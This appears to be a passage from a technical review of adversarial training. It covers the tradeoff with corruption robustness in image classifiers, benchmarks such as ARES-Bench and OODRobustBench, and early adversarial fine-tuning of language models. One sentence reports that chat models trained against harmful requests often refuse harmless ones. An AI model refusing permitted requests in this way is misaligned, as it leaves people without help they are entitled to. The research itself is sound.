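Training one network on both losses raises clean accuracy by three points but lowers accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by more than four, while accuracy on corruptions stays level. Friendly adversarial training also loses adversarial accuracy, and it gains less than one point on corruptions. TRADES can shift the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy in either direction, depending on its settings. With a higher weight on robustness, it had 47.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack in the *Robust Alignment* experiments but only 79.7% clean accuracy.

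Both two-copy averages improved all four scores over ordinary adversarial training. The three-copy average was slightly more accurate on corruptions but about one point less accurate under ℓ∞ attack. On a wider network, averaging the clean and ℓ∞ copies raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.0%, corruption accuracy from 74.8% to 79.3% and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 46.1% to 52.9%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it raised corruption accuracy from 41.4% to 48.5% and left accuracy under ℓ∞ attack almost unchanged, at 24.0%. The method also slightly improved clean and adversarial accuracy on ImageNet, but the corruption tests covered only the CIFAR datasets.

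The size of the joint gain depends on the baseline. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment* has 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, which is 2.3 points more under attack than the one in the table. The average of the clean and ℓ∞ copies is far more accurate than that network on clean images but slightly less robust to attack. Averaging weights over the course of training can also help without separate tasks. *Robust Alignment* lists a published result for adversarial training with ordinary weight averaging of 83.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% accuracy under attack, on a slightly different ResNet-18.

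Some of the corruption figures in *Generalist++* are also hard to interpret. The paper describes them as accuracy at severity 5, but they may be averages over all five severities, because one of them, 75.2%, is higher than the 73.8% all-severity average that Kireev and colleagues measured with the same kind of network and radius. Three rival methods that train against several norms, left out of the table above, score only 37% to 54% on CIFAR-10-C, despite clean accuracies of 73% to 83%. One of them, on the wider network, scores 48.8% on CIFAR-10-C but 85.8% on CIFAR-10-P, a related test with sequences of gradually changing images. The low scores seem more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers prepared the test images than from a real collapse in accuracy.

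If the figures are averages over all severities, the best joint network is about three points more accurate on corruptions than Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 (77.8% against 74.6%). It is still more than five points behind their network trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and almost nine behind AugMix. In that case, weight averaging improved the tradeoff but did not remove it, because the networks that do best on corruptions were still not trained to resist attacks at the usual radius.

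## Whether larger data, pretraining and transformers remove the tradeoff

Newer network designs and larger datasets have improved robustness to both adversarial attacks and natural corruptions, but have not removed the tradeoff in the comparisons published so far. In a study of 55 ImageNet models, adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score for 13 of 14 network designs. Adversarial training on about a billion web images recovers much of the lost clean accuracy, but a test on image captions still shows large losses on foggy and low-contrast images.

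### ARES-Bench

The 55 models come from ARES-Bench, the benchmark in which Liu and colleagues also measured frequency bias. They include convolutional networks, from the older VGG to the recent ConvNeXt, and four families of transformers (ViT, XCiT, T2T and Swin). Some had only standard training on ImageNet. Others were first pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes, or on images without labels. For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and three PGD steps, and they added several robust networks that other groups had published.

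The benchmark runs ten tests on each model: three on ordinary images, four on unusual images such as new viewpoints and artistic renditions, and three on artificially altered images. Only ImageNet-C, one of the last three, tests common corruptions. The benchmark reports the ImageNet-C result as 1 − mCE, in percent, so AlexNet scores 0 and a perfect network would score 100. A score of 40 means that a network's errors average 60% of AlexNet's.

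The table gives results for 11 of the 14 designs that have both a standard and an adversarially trained version. The last column shows results for standard networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%), standard → adversarial | ImageNet-C score, standard → adversarial | Change | ImageNet-C score, standard with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 23.3 → 15.3 | −8.0 | – |
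| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 30.7 → 24.4 | −6.3 | – |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 → 70.1 | 40.4 → 18.5 | −21.9 | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 → 76.1 | 50.5 → 36.5 | −14.0 | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 55.4 → 40.7 | −14.7 | 63.7 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 → 70.2 | 32.0 → 27.8 | −4.2 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 34.3 → 36.6 | +2.3 | 57.5 |
| XCiT-S | 82.4 → 73.3 | 50.1 → 28.5 | −21.6 | – |
| XCiT-L | 83.0 → 75.1 | 50.2 → 32.0 | −18.2 | – |
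| Swin-S | 83.2 → 75.8 | 45.1 → 37.1 | −8.0 | 50.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 45.6 → 39.3 | −6.3 | 56.4 |

Larger networks score higher with either standard or adversarial training, but size does not reliably close the gap between them. The gap is slightly smaller for the larger Swin and XCiT networks than for the small ones, and stays at 14 to 15 points for ConvNeXt. Adversarial training raises ConvNeXt-L's mCE by a third, from 44.6 to 59.3, compared with only a tenth for ResNet-50.

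Part of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has 78.1% clean accuracy and scores 40.7 on ImageNet-C, while four standard ResNets and DenseNets with nearly the same clean accuracy (77.3% to 78.2%) score 29.6 to 33.6. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L therefore seems to have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. The comparison is rough because ConvNeXt is a newer design and its training included strong data augmentation.

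Differences in training also make it hard to compare losses between designs. Liu's group downloaded most of the standard networks instead of training them, so the two networks in a pair can differ in more than the adversarial perturbations. The standard Wide ResNet-50 is more accurate on clean images than the much deeper ResNet-152, which suggests that it had a better training recipe. That would make its loss look larger. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the adversarial XCiT networks with only weak augmentation. The Swin networks trained with several strong augmentations, which may explain part of their smaller loss.

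Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against corruption severity. They attribute the flatter curves of adversarially trained networks at high severities to a greater reliance on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture first. But the curves may also flatten because a network that has lost most of its accuracy at moderate severities has less accuracy left to lose. The benchmark combines all 15 corruptions into one score, so it does not show whether the newer designs still lose the most accuracy in fog and low contrast.

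### The ViT exception

ViT-B is the only network whose ImageNet-C score rose with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for ViT, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than other designs and so needs more varied data. But the score of ViT-S, a smaller version of the same design, fell by 4.2 points. Both networks improved on the average of all ten tests.

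A weak baseline explains the exception at least as well. The standard ViT-B had a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, about eight points below the standard Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which are about the same size. The standard ViT-L reached only 75.2%, despite having more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B. Better training would probably have made both ViTs more accurate.

Better training without attacks improved corruption robustness far more than adversarial training did. With MAE pretraining, which teaches a model to fill in hidden parts of unlabeled images, ViT-B reached 83.6% clean accuracy and an ImageNet-C score of 49.4. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, it reached 84.6% and 57.5. The adversarially trained ViT-B scored 36.6 on ImageNet-C.

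The result still supports the idea that adversarial examples can make up for missing augmentation. It does not show that transformers avoid the tradeoff, because the adversarially trained Swin and XCiT networks all did worse than their well-trained standard versions.

### Whether the tradeoff is inherent

Liu and colleagues conclude that any given network design has an inherent tradeoff between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes. Their results on common corruptions support a narrower claim, that networks conventionally trained to resist attacks at 4/255 usually do worse than standard networks.

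A radius of 4/255 is very large for improving robustness to corruptions. A perturbation that changes every color value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, at least 60 times the best ℓ2 radius that Kireev and colleagues found for corruptions on 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, their smaller radii turned a slight loss into a clear gain. Liu's group trained at only one radius, so the benchmark does not test whether a Swin or ConvNeXt network would gain from a smaller one.

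The benchmark includes one published network trained at a larger radius, a ResNet-152 with extra denoising layers. (The paper gives the radius as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.) The network scored 17.5 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.4 for the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 and 30.7 for the standard one. This order is consistent with the loss of corruption robustness growing with the radius, although the networks also differ in design and training.

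AdvProp lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of every EfficientNet tested, which is a further reason to doubt that training on adversarial examples must hurt corruption robustness. Those networks were not meant to resist attacks, so the result does not contradict the narrower claim that resistance to attacks trades off against corruption robustness. A real test of that claim would be to train a modern network at several perturbation radii and report its corruption accuracy and adversarial accuracy at each.

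### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining greatly raises the ImageNet-C scores of standard networks, but the available evidence on clean accuracy suggests it may help adversarially trained networks less. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-B that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Training went faster, but clean accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 77.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 57%.

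During this training, clean accuracy dropped and then only partly recovered, which suggests that the network lost some of what it had learned. ViT-B did worse when it started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, than when it started from random weights. Its clean accuracy was 69.0% rather than 74.7%, and its accuracy under attack was 42.8% rather than 49.7%. Liu's group reports no ImageNet-C scores for these experiments.

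Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, had more success starting from networks already trained normally on ImageNet. They could then use strong augmentation from the beginning, which had made adversarial training fail when they started from random weights. For ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt, the full recipe raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 72.4% and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 37.1% to 48.6%. Like Liu's group, they found no further benefit from starting with ImageNet-21K networks.

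Much of the loss in clean accuracy remained. Singh's group trained seven networks with a convolutional stem, which uses several small, overlapping filters in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. Their clean accuracies were 79.2% to 82.6% before adversarial training and 70.0% to 76.3% after it, an average drop of about seven or eight points.

The stem hardly changed ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy or its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, but it raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 38.0% to 48.4% and under ℓ1 attacks from 14.9% to 24.5%. Two networks with similar clean and ℓ∞ accuracy can therefore differ greatly under perturbations not used in training. Singh and colleagues compared their networks on clean images and attacks, and those results don't establish how well the networks handle corruptions.

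Pretraining also does not guarantee that robustness to one corruption transfers to another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K showed no such transfer between Gaussian noise and blur.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

If adversarial training erases what a network learned in pretraining, one solution is to use attacks during pretraining too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with their AdvXL method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their largest network, a ViT-g, has about a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier adversarially trained networks. They trained it on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion web images with captions.

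Web images have no class labels, so AdvXL uses the captions instead. A fixed text encoder turns each caption into a vector v, and the network under training turns each image into a vector u, both of length 1. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

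The first term is small when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. The second is small when a caption matches its own image better than the other images. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The attacker changes the images to raise this loss, within the usual ℓ∞ limit.

To limit computation, AdvXL does most of its training on very small images with weak attacks, then trains briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. In a test on ViT-B, shrinking the first-stage images to 112 by 112 pixels cut that stage's computation by three-quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack by 2.0 points.

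The ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The table of released models lists its clean accuracy as 83.9%, five points above the best adversarially trained network in ARES-Bench and nearly equal to that of the standard ConvNeXt-L trained without extra data. But ConvNeXt-L has less than a fifth as many parameters, and with ImageNet-21K pretraining it reaches 86.6%. A standard network as large as the ViT-g and trained on as many images would probably do at least as well, so AdvXL has narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but not closed it.

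The gap in corruption accuracy is unknown. Wang, Li and colleagues evaluate their networks on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and their table of released models includes no ImageNet-C scores. The weights are public, so the gap could be measured without new training.

The same evidence is missing for small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes adversarial training on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. Its scaling laws predict accuracy under attack, but they don't include corruption tests, so they don't show whether more data also reduces the losses in fog and low contrast.

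### Robust image encoders on corrupted images

Some evidence about AdvXL and corruptions comes from LLaVA, which describes images in words by passing the output of an image encoder, normally CLIP's, to a language model. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with AdvXL's ViT-g and had the model caption corrupted photographs.

They compared it with FARE, a version of CLIP with two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. FARE trains the encoder to keep its output on attacked images close to the original CLIP's output. Both robust encoders used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which measures their similarity to captions written by people. They then calculated how much of the score at severity 1 (S₁) each model had lost by severity 5 (S₅):

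$$\text{drop}=100\times\frac{S_1-S_5}{S_1}$$

The table shows the drop in percent, so lower is better. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 27.9 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 53.3 | 28.1 |
| Impulse noise | 28.7 | 53.0 | 25.7 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
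| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 25.4 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 56.7 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 |
| *All 15 corruptions* | 24.3 | 51.6 | 34.2 |
| *The 13 other than fog and contrast* | 24.5 | 45.8 | 27.7 |

The pattern is similar to the one on CIFAR-10. AdvXL loses less than CLIP on glass blur, JPEG compression and two kinds of noise, but far more on fog and contrast. Without those two corruptions, its average drop is only about three points larger than CLIP's. At the highest severity of contrast corruption, the model keeps almost none of its score with either robust encoder. Scaling to a billion parameters and more than a billion images has not removed the weakness on fog and contrast.

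AdvXL loses less than FARE on every corruption except contrast, which suggests that large-scale adversarial training does less harm than short fine-tuning. Malik's group also believes that fine-tuning caused FARE's losses by damaging what CLIP had learned. However, the language model in Robust-LLaVA was trained together with its robust encoder, which may also have helped it cope with corrupted images.

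Like any relative score, the drop can favor a model that starts lower, because it has less to lose. On clean photographs, the model scored 126.5 with CLIP and 110.4 with AdvXL. If neither lost anything at severity 1, their scores under the strongest Gaussian noise would be about 84 and 80, so CLIP would still be ahead despite its larger drop. Malik and colleagues write that CLIP performed best on every type of corruption. CLIP's encoder is also smaller than AdvXL's, with about 300 million parameters, so the comparison does not show how a standard encoder of AdvXL's size would do.

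An encoder can also become more stable without becoming more useful. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP encoders react much less to random noise, on average over 16 datasets. Yet FARE's caption scores fall much more than CLIP's under the benchmark's noise. The benchmark's noise may be far stronger than the noise in that paper, or the fine-tuned encoders may have become less sensitive to objects as well as to noise. The second explanation would fit the collapse at low contrast, where differences between pixels are small.

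The most promising robust version of CLIP has not yet been tested on corruptions. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B with attacks from the start. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, it classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.6% for the best standard CLIP in their comparison. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 35.4% for FARE. A LLaVA model with ΔCLIP also described clean photographs almost as well as one with standard CLIP, scoring 120.1 against 121.7.

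ΔCLIP's good results on clean images do not extend to the satellite images in EuroSAT, where its accuracy was 37.8%, against 61.4% for standard CLIP. ΔCLIP is also the larger network and had different training data, so a standard model with the same size and data might be further ahead. The paper's four groups of tests cover recognition, two kinds of attack, and reasoning and hallucination. Captions of foggy and low-contrast photographs would be a harder test, because AdvXL failed on those images despite training on the same collection.

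## Results on renditions, sketches and newly collected photographs

Adversarial training often makes an ImageNet network more accurate on cartoons, paintings and other pictures in an unfamiliar style, but less accurate on newly collected photographs. Most of the loss on ordinary new photographs comes from lower clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack also falls sharply when the images differ from the training data, even in adversarially trained networks.

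### Changes of style and new photographs

Besides ImageNet-C, the ARES-Bench comparison by Liu and colleagues includes seven test sets that differ from the original ImageNet images:

- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.
- **Stylized-ImageNet** repaints ImageNet photographs in other styles, which changes their textures but mostly keeps their shapes.
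- **ImageNetV2** has 10,000 new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, intended as a fresh version of the original test set.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints.
- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 unedited photographs that ResNet-50 networks tend to misclassify.
- **ImageNet-V** has 10,000 images of 3D objects from viewpoints that an attack algorithm chose to cause errors.

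The table gives accuracy in percent. In the second and third columns, the first figure is for standard training and the second for adversarial training. The last two columns are for networks without adversarial training.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-101, standard | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 83.8 → 77.1 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
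| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 38.7 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 26.4 | 48.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 → 13.2 | 21.5 → 23.6 | 9.1 | 25.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 73.7 → 64.9 | 65.7 | 76.0 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 19.1 | 30.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 → 2.6 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 5.1 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet-V | 12.5 → 7.5 | 19.9 → 11.5 | 13.6 | 24.5 |

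Across the 14 designs trained both with and without adversarial training, adversarial training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R for 13 and on Stylized-ImageNet for 11. On sketches, it raised accuracy for eight, lowered it for five and left one unchanged. It lowered accuracy for all 14 on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, and for 13 on ImageNet-A.

The one gain on ImageNet-A, for ResNet-50, means little because the set's photographs were chosen for being ones that standard ResNet-50s misclassify, so the standard network's accuracy is almost zero to begin with. The largest loss from a change of style was on sketches, where the Wide ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 32.5% to 23.8%. As on ImageNet-C, part of that loss may be because its standard version was better trained.

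### How much lower clean accuracy explains

Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy to 77.1%, almost the same as a standard ResNet-101's. The two networks' accuracies on ImageNetV2 are also within a point of each other, so ConvNeXt-B's loss there is about as large as expected from its drop in clean accuracy.

The loss on ImageNet-A is much larger, at 24 points. A network that loses seven points of clean accuracy could lose far more on ImageNet-A, because accuracy on that set rises steeply with clean accuracy. Among standard networks, ImageNet-A accuracy is 5.1% for ResNet-101, 16.3% for Wide ResNet-50 (81.5% clean accuracy) and 36.6% for ConvNeXt-B. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B is still seven points ahead of ResNet-101 on this set.

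The adversarially trained model scores two to three points below ResNet-101 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, so adversarial training may do some additional harm when the viewpoint or background changes. That would fit Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds.

On the three style sets, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B is 14 to 18 points ahead of ResNet-101. Most of that lead comes from the newer design and its training, since the standard ConvNeXt-B is already 12 to 13 points ahead.

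Even ResNet-50's small loss on sketches may come from lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 21.8% on sketches, while a standard VGG-13, an older design, scores 15.4% although its clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

### Greater reliance on shape

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a greater reliance on shape. Standard ImageNet networks depend heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can disturb a fine texture more easily than a strong outline, so adversarial training should favor outlines. This would help with cartoons and sketches, which keep the outline but not the texture.

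Stylized-ImageNet tests this explanation most directly, because it changes the texture of the same photographs. For eight designs, ARES-Bench has both an adversarially trained version and a standard version pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The pretrained version was better on sketches for all eight and on ImageNet-R for seven, but the adversarially trained version was better on Stylized-ImageNet for six. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce dependence on texture in a way that a larger training set does not. However, three XCiT transformers became slightly less accurate on Stylized-ImageNet after adversarial training.

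Liu and colleagues report that shape-reliant networks do not cope better with natural changes in general, contrary to what earlier researchers had expected. New photographs in the usual style still have their usual textures, so relying less on texture brings no benefit to offset the lower clean accuracy. A new viewpoint changes an object's outline, so a network that relies on shape may have more trouble with it.

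The losses in fog and low contrast are harder to explain this way, because both leave an object's outline in place. The outline may become too faint for these networks, unlike black lines on white paper, but the ARES-Bench results do not test this directly.

For ConvNeXt-B, pretraining on ImageNet-21K without adversarial training gave the highest accuracy on all seven sets. The gains from adversarial training give useful evidence about what the network learns, but pretraining is the better way to raise accuracy on these images.

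### Networks trained with small radii

The ARES-Bench networks were trained with a perturbation radius chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead tuned their networks for common corruptions, then tested them on three of these datasets, using only the classes in their 100-class ImageNet task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
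|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5 | 18.1 | 33.2 | 5.0 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3 | 17.7 | 33.2 | 5.5 |
| RLAT | 86.5 | 17.7 | 33.1 | 6.3 |
| PAT with Fast-LPA | 71.5 | 17.7 | 34.6 | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 86.7 | 20.1 | 31.5 | 5.5 |
| Stylized images | 86.6 | 62.5 | 35.1 | 6.5 |
| Stylized images and RLAT | 86.5 | 63.4 | 37.0 | 6.5 |

The small radii avoid the large losses on ImageNet-A but bring almost none of the gain on renditions. Only Stylized-ImageNet improves consistently, by 1.1 to 1.5 points. PAT, whose radius was chosen to resist attacks, beats standard training by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R even though its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. PAT uses a larger network than the others, so the radius may not be the only reason, but the results suggest that the shift toward shape needs a radius large enough to reduce clean accuracy.

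Training on stylized images raised accuracy by 46 points on Stylized-ImageNet but by only two points on ImageNet-R. Kireev and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every kind of change, and that gains are small unless the training images resemble the test images.

### Attacks on changed images

The results so far in this section are for unattacked images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well networks resist attacks when the images have also changed in some other way. They tested 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, on the 15 common corruptions and on four sets of new images for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked every image within the usual radius, using an attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives nearly the same results.

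Compared with the ordinary test set, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. For the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the drop was 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 38 on renditions.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. But attacks also succeed more often on the images that the network otherwise classifies correctly. The best ImageNet network, a Swin-L, had 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.8% adversarial accuracy, so about three quarters of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. On the changed images, it averaged 45.8% clean accuracy and 23.6% adversarial accuracy, so only about half stayed correct.

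### A linear trend and its limits

Despite these losses, a network's ranking on the ordinary test set usually predicts its ranking on changed images. For most changes, adversarial accuracy on the changed images, R_shift, lies close to a straight line:

$$R_{\text{shift}} \approx a\,R_{\text{test}} + b$$

R_test is adversarial accuracy on the ordinary test set, and a and b are constants that Li and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of change. The line usually explains more than 90% of the variation between networks. It fits less well for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

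Accuracy without an attack follows a similar trend. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy explains almost none of the variation in accuracy on noisy images among standard networks, but about 80% among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues' explanation is that noise harms standard networks by very different amounts, and adversarial training reduces both the harm and how much it varies between networks.

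The slope a measures how much of an improvement in adversarial accuracy on ordinary images carries over to changed images. For fog on ImageNet it is only about 0.1, so ten more points on ordinary images add roughly one point in fog. The researchers estimate the best that current methods could achieve on changed images by setting R_test to 100%. Averaged over all the changes, this estimate is 66% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 71% for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 43% for ImageNet networks.

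These limits are rough estimates. The best ImageNet network in the study reached about 60%, so the line extends 40 points beyond the data. The estimates also assume that future methods will follow the same trend.

Most improvements move a network along the line instead of above it. Training one large CIFAR-10 network with extra real images raised its adversarial accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on the test set and from 35.9% to 42.6% on changed images. The gain on changed images was only 0.4 points more than the line predicts. Larger networks, newer designs and training against several kinds of attack also leave networks within about two points of the line. One method designed for both attacks and changed images reached 26.2% adversarial accuracy on changed images, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

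Three training methods were 9 to 16 points above a similar line for attacks they had not trained on, such as color changes and spatial distortions. But on changed images, the same three were level with the line or up to one point below it. Protection against unfamiliar attacks is therefore separate from protection on unfamiliar images.

A few networks fall far below the line under noise. One published CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine. Three other networks trained by the same method did not have this problem, so the cause may be that one training run. Networks trained with both adversarial training and AutoAugment consistently had unusually large losses under noise, even though AutoAugment alone raised accuracy on noisy images in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

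The study also measured how well networks designed to handle corruptions resist adversarial attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The figures for changed images weight the corruptions and the new image sets equally.

| Network | Clean | Changed images | Attacked | Changed and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
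| Wide ResNet trained with generated images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Adaptive smoothing (two large networks combined) | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 |
| Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The networks by Kireev's group and CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for common corruptions, have almost no protection against attacks at this radius. This confirms that robustness to corruptions does not require robustness to ordinary attacks. The adaptive smoothing model comes within 1.3 points of Kireev's network on changed images while keeping 69.5% adversarial accuracy. However, it is far larger, and a standard model of the same size might do better on changed images.

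### Object detection and segmentation

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further for another task. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether robust networks stay robust after this step. They fine-tuned whole networks to locate objects in photographs or to label every pixel (segmentation), then applied the 15 common corruptions to the test images. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each network lost, so lower is better.

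| ImageNet training | ImageNet | Object detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.3 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 1 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 3 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 5 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Swin-T, standard | 15.1 | 18.1 | 15.3 |

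The order of the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet reverses in the other two tasks, so the smallest radius gives the smallest loss on ImageNet but the largest in the others. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness carry over to other tasks. Earlier studies they cite found that it helps ImageNet networks adapt to other classification tasks when the images are clean.

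All four adversarially trained networks lost a smaller share of their clean scores than the standard ResNet-50 did in both tasks. But clean scores fell as the radius grew, so a smaller relative loss does not necessarily mean a higher score on corrupted images.

Fine-tuning can also erase robustness learned on ImageNet. DeepAugment and AugMix nearly halved the loss on ImageNet but reduced it by less than a fifth in detection. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from a network's design survives fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the design. Swin-T, a small transformer with no special training for robustness, lost the smallest share in both tasks. Yamada and Otani did not test an adversarially trained Swin, so the effect of combining that design with adversarial training is unknown.

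## Adversarial training of language models and unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial training made the language models of 2019 and 2020 more accurate on both ordinary and unfamiliar text, whereas it usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. In later chat models, training against harmful requests hardly changes scores on general-knowledge tests but often makes the models refuse harmless requests. There is very little evidence about typos and other accidental errors, which are the closest equivalent in text to common image corruptions.

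### Why text needs a different perturbation set

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by one level, but can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "cat". Replacing a token can also change the meaning of a sentence, and therefore the correct answer.

Most methods therefore perturb numbers inside the model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and PGD can change those numbers the same way it changes pixels. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of later layers instead, much as RLAT does in image classifiers. Other methods search for harmful word substitutions or rephrasings, which produces real text but can take far more computation.

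A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, and a small ball around the original embeddings leaves out many real errors. *Robust Encodings* (2020) points out that different misspellings can split into different numbers of tokens, so a gradient search cannot move between them. A typo that changes the number of tokens puts the sentence outside the ball, so adversarial training on embeddings can help with it only indirectly, as with heavy fog in images.

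### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Three early methods applied adversarial training to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that researchers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, perturbed the embeddings X of a whole input during fine-tuning. Each inner step is an ordinary PGD step in the ℓ2 norm, and its backward pass also gives the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from every perturbation rather than only the last.

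Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty for predictions that change under a small perturbation:

$$L(\theta,X,y)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(f(X+\delta),f(X)\big)$$

D measures how much two predictions disagree. The radius ε is 0.00001, and SMART finds δ with a single gradient step. SMART also limits how far each weight update can move the model's predictions. ALUM, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, uses a similar penalty and the same radius, but can apply them during pretraining, when the model learns to fill in missing words.

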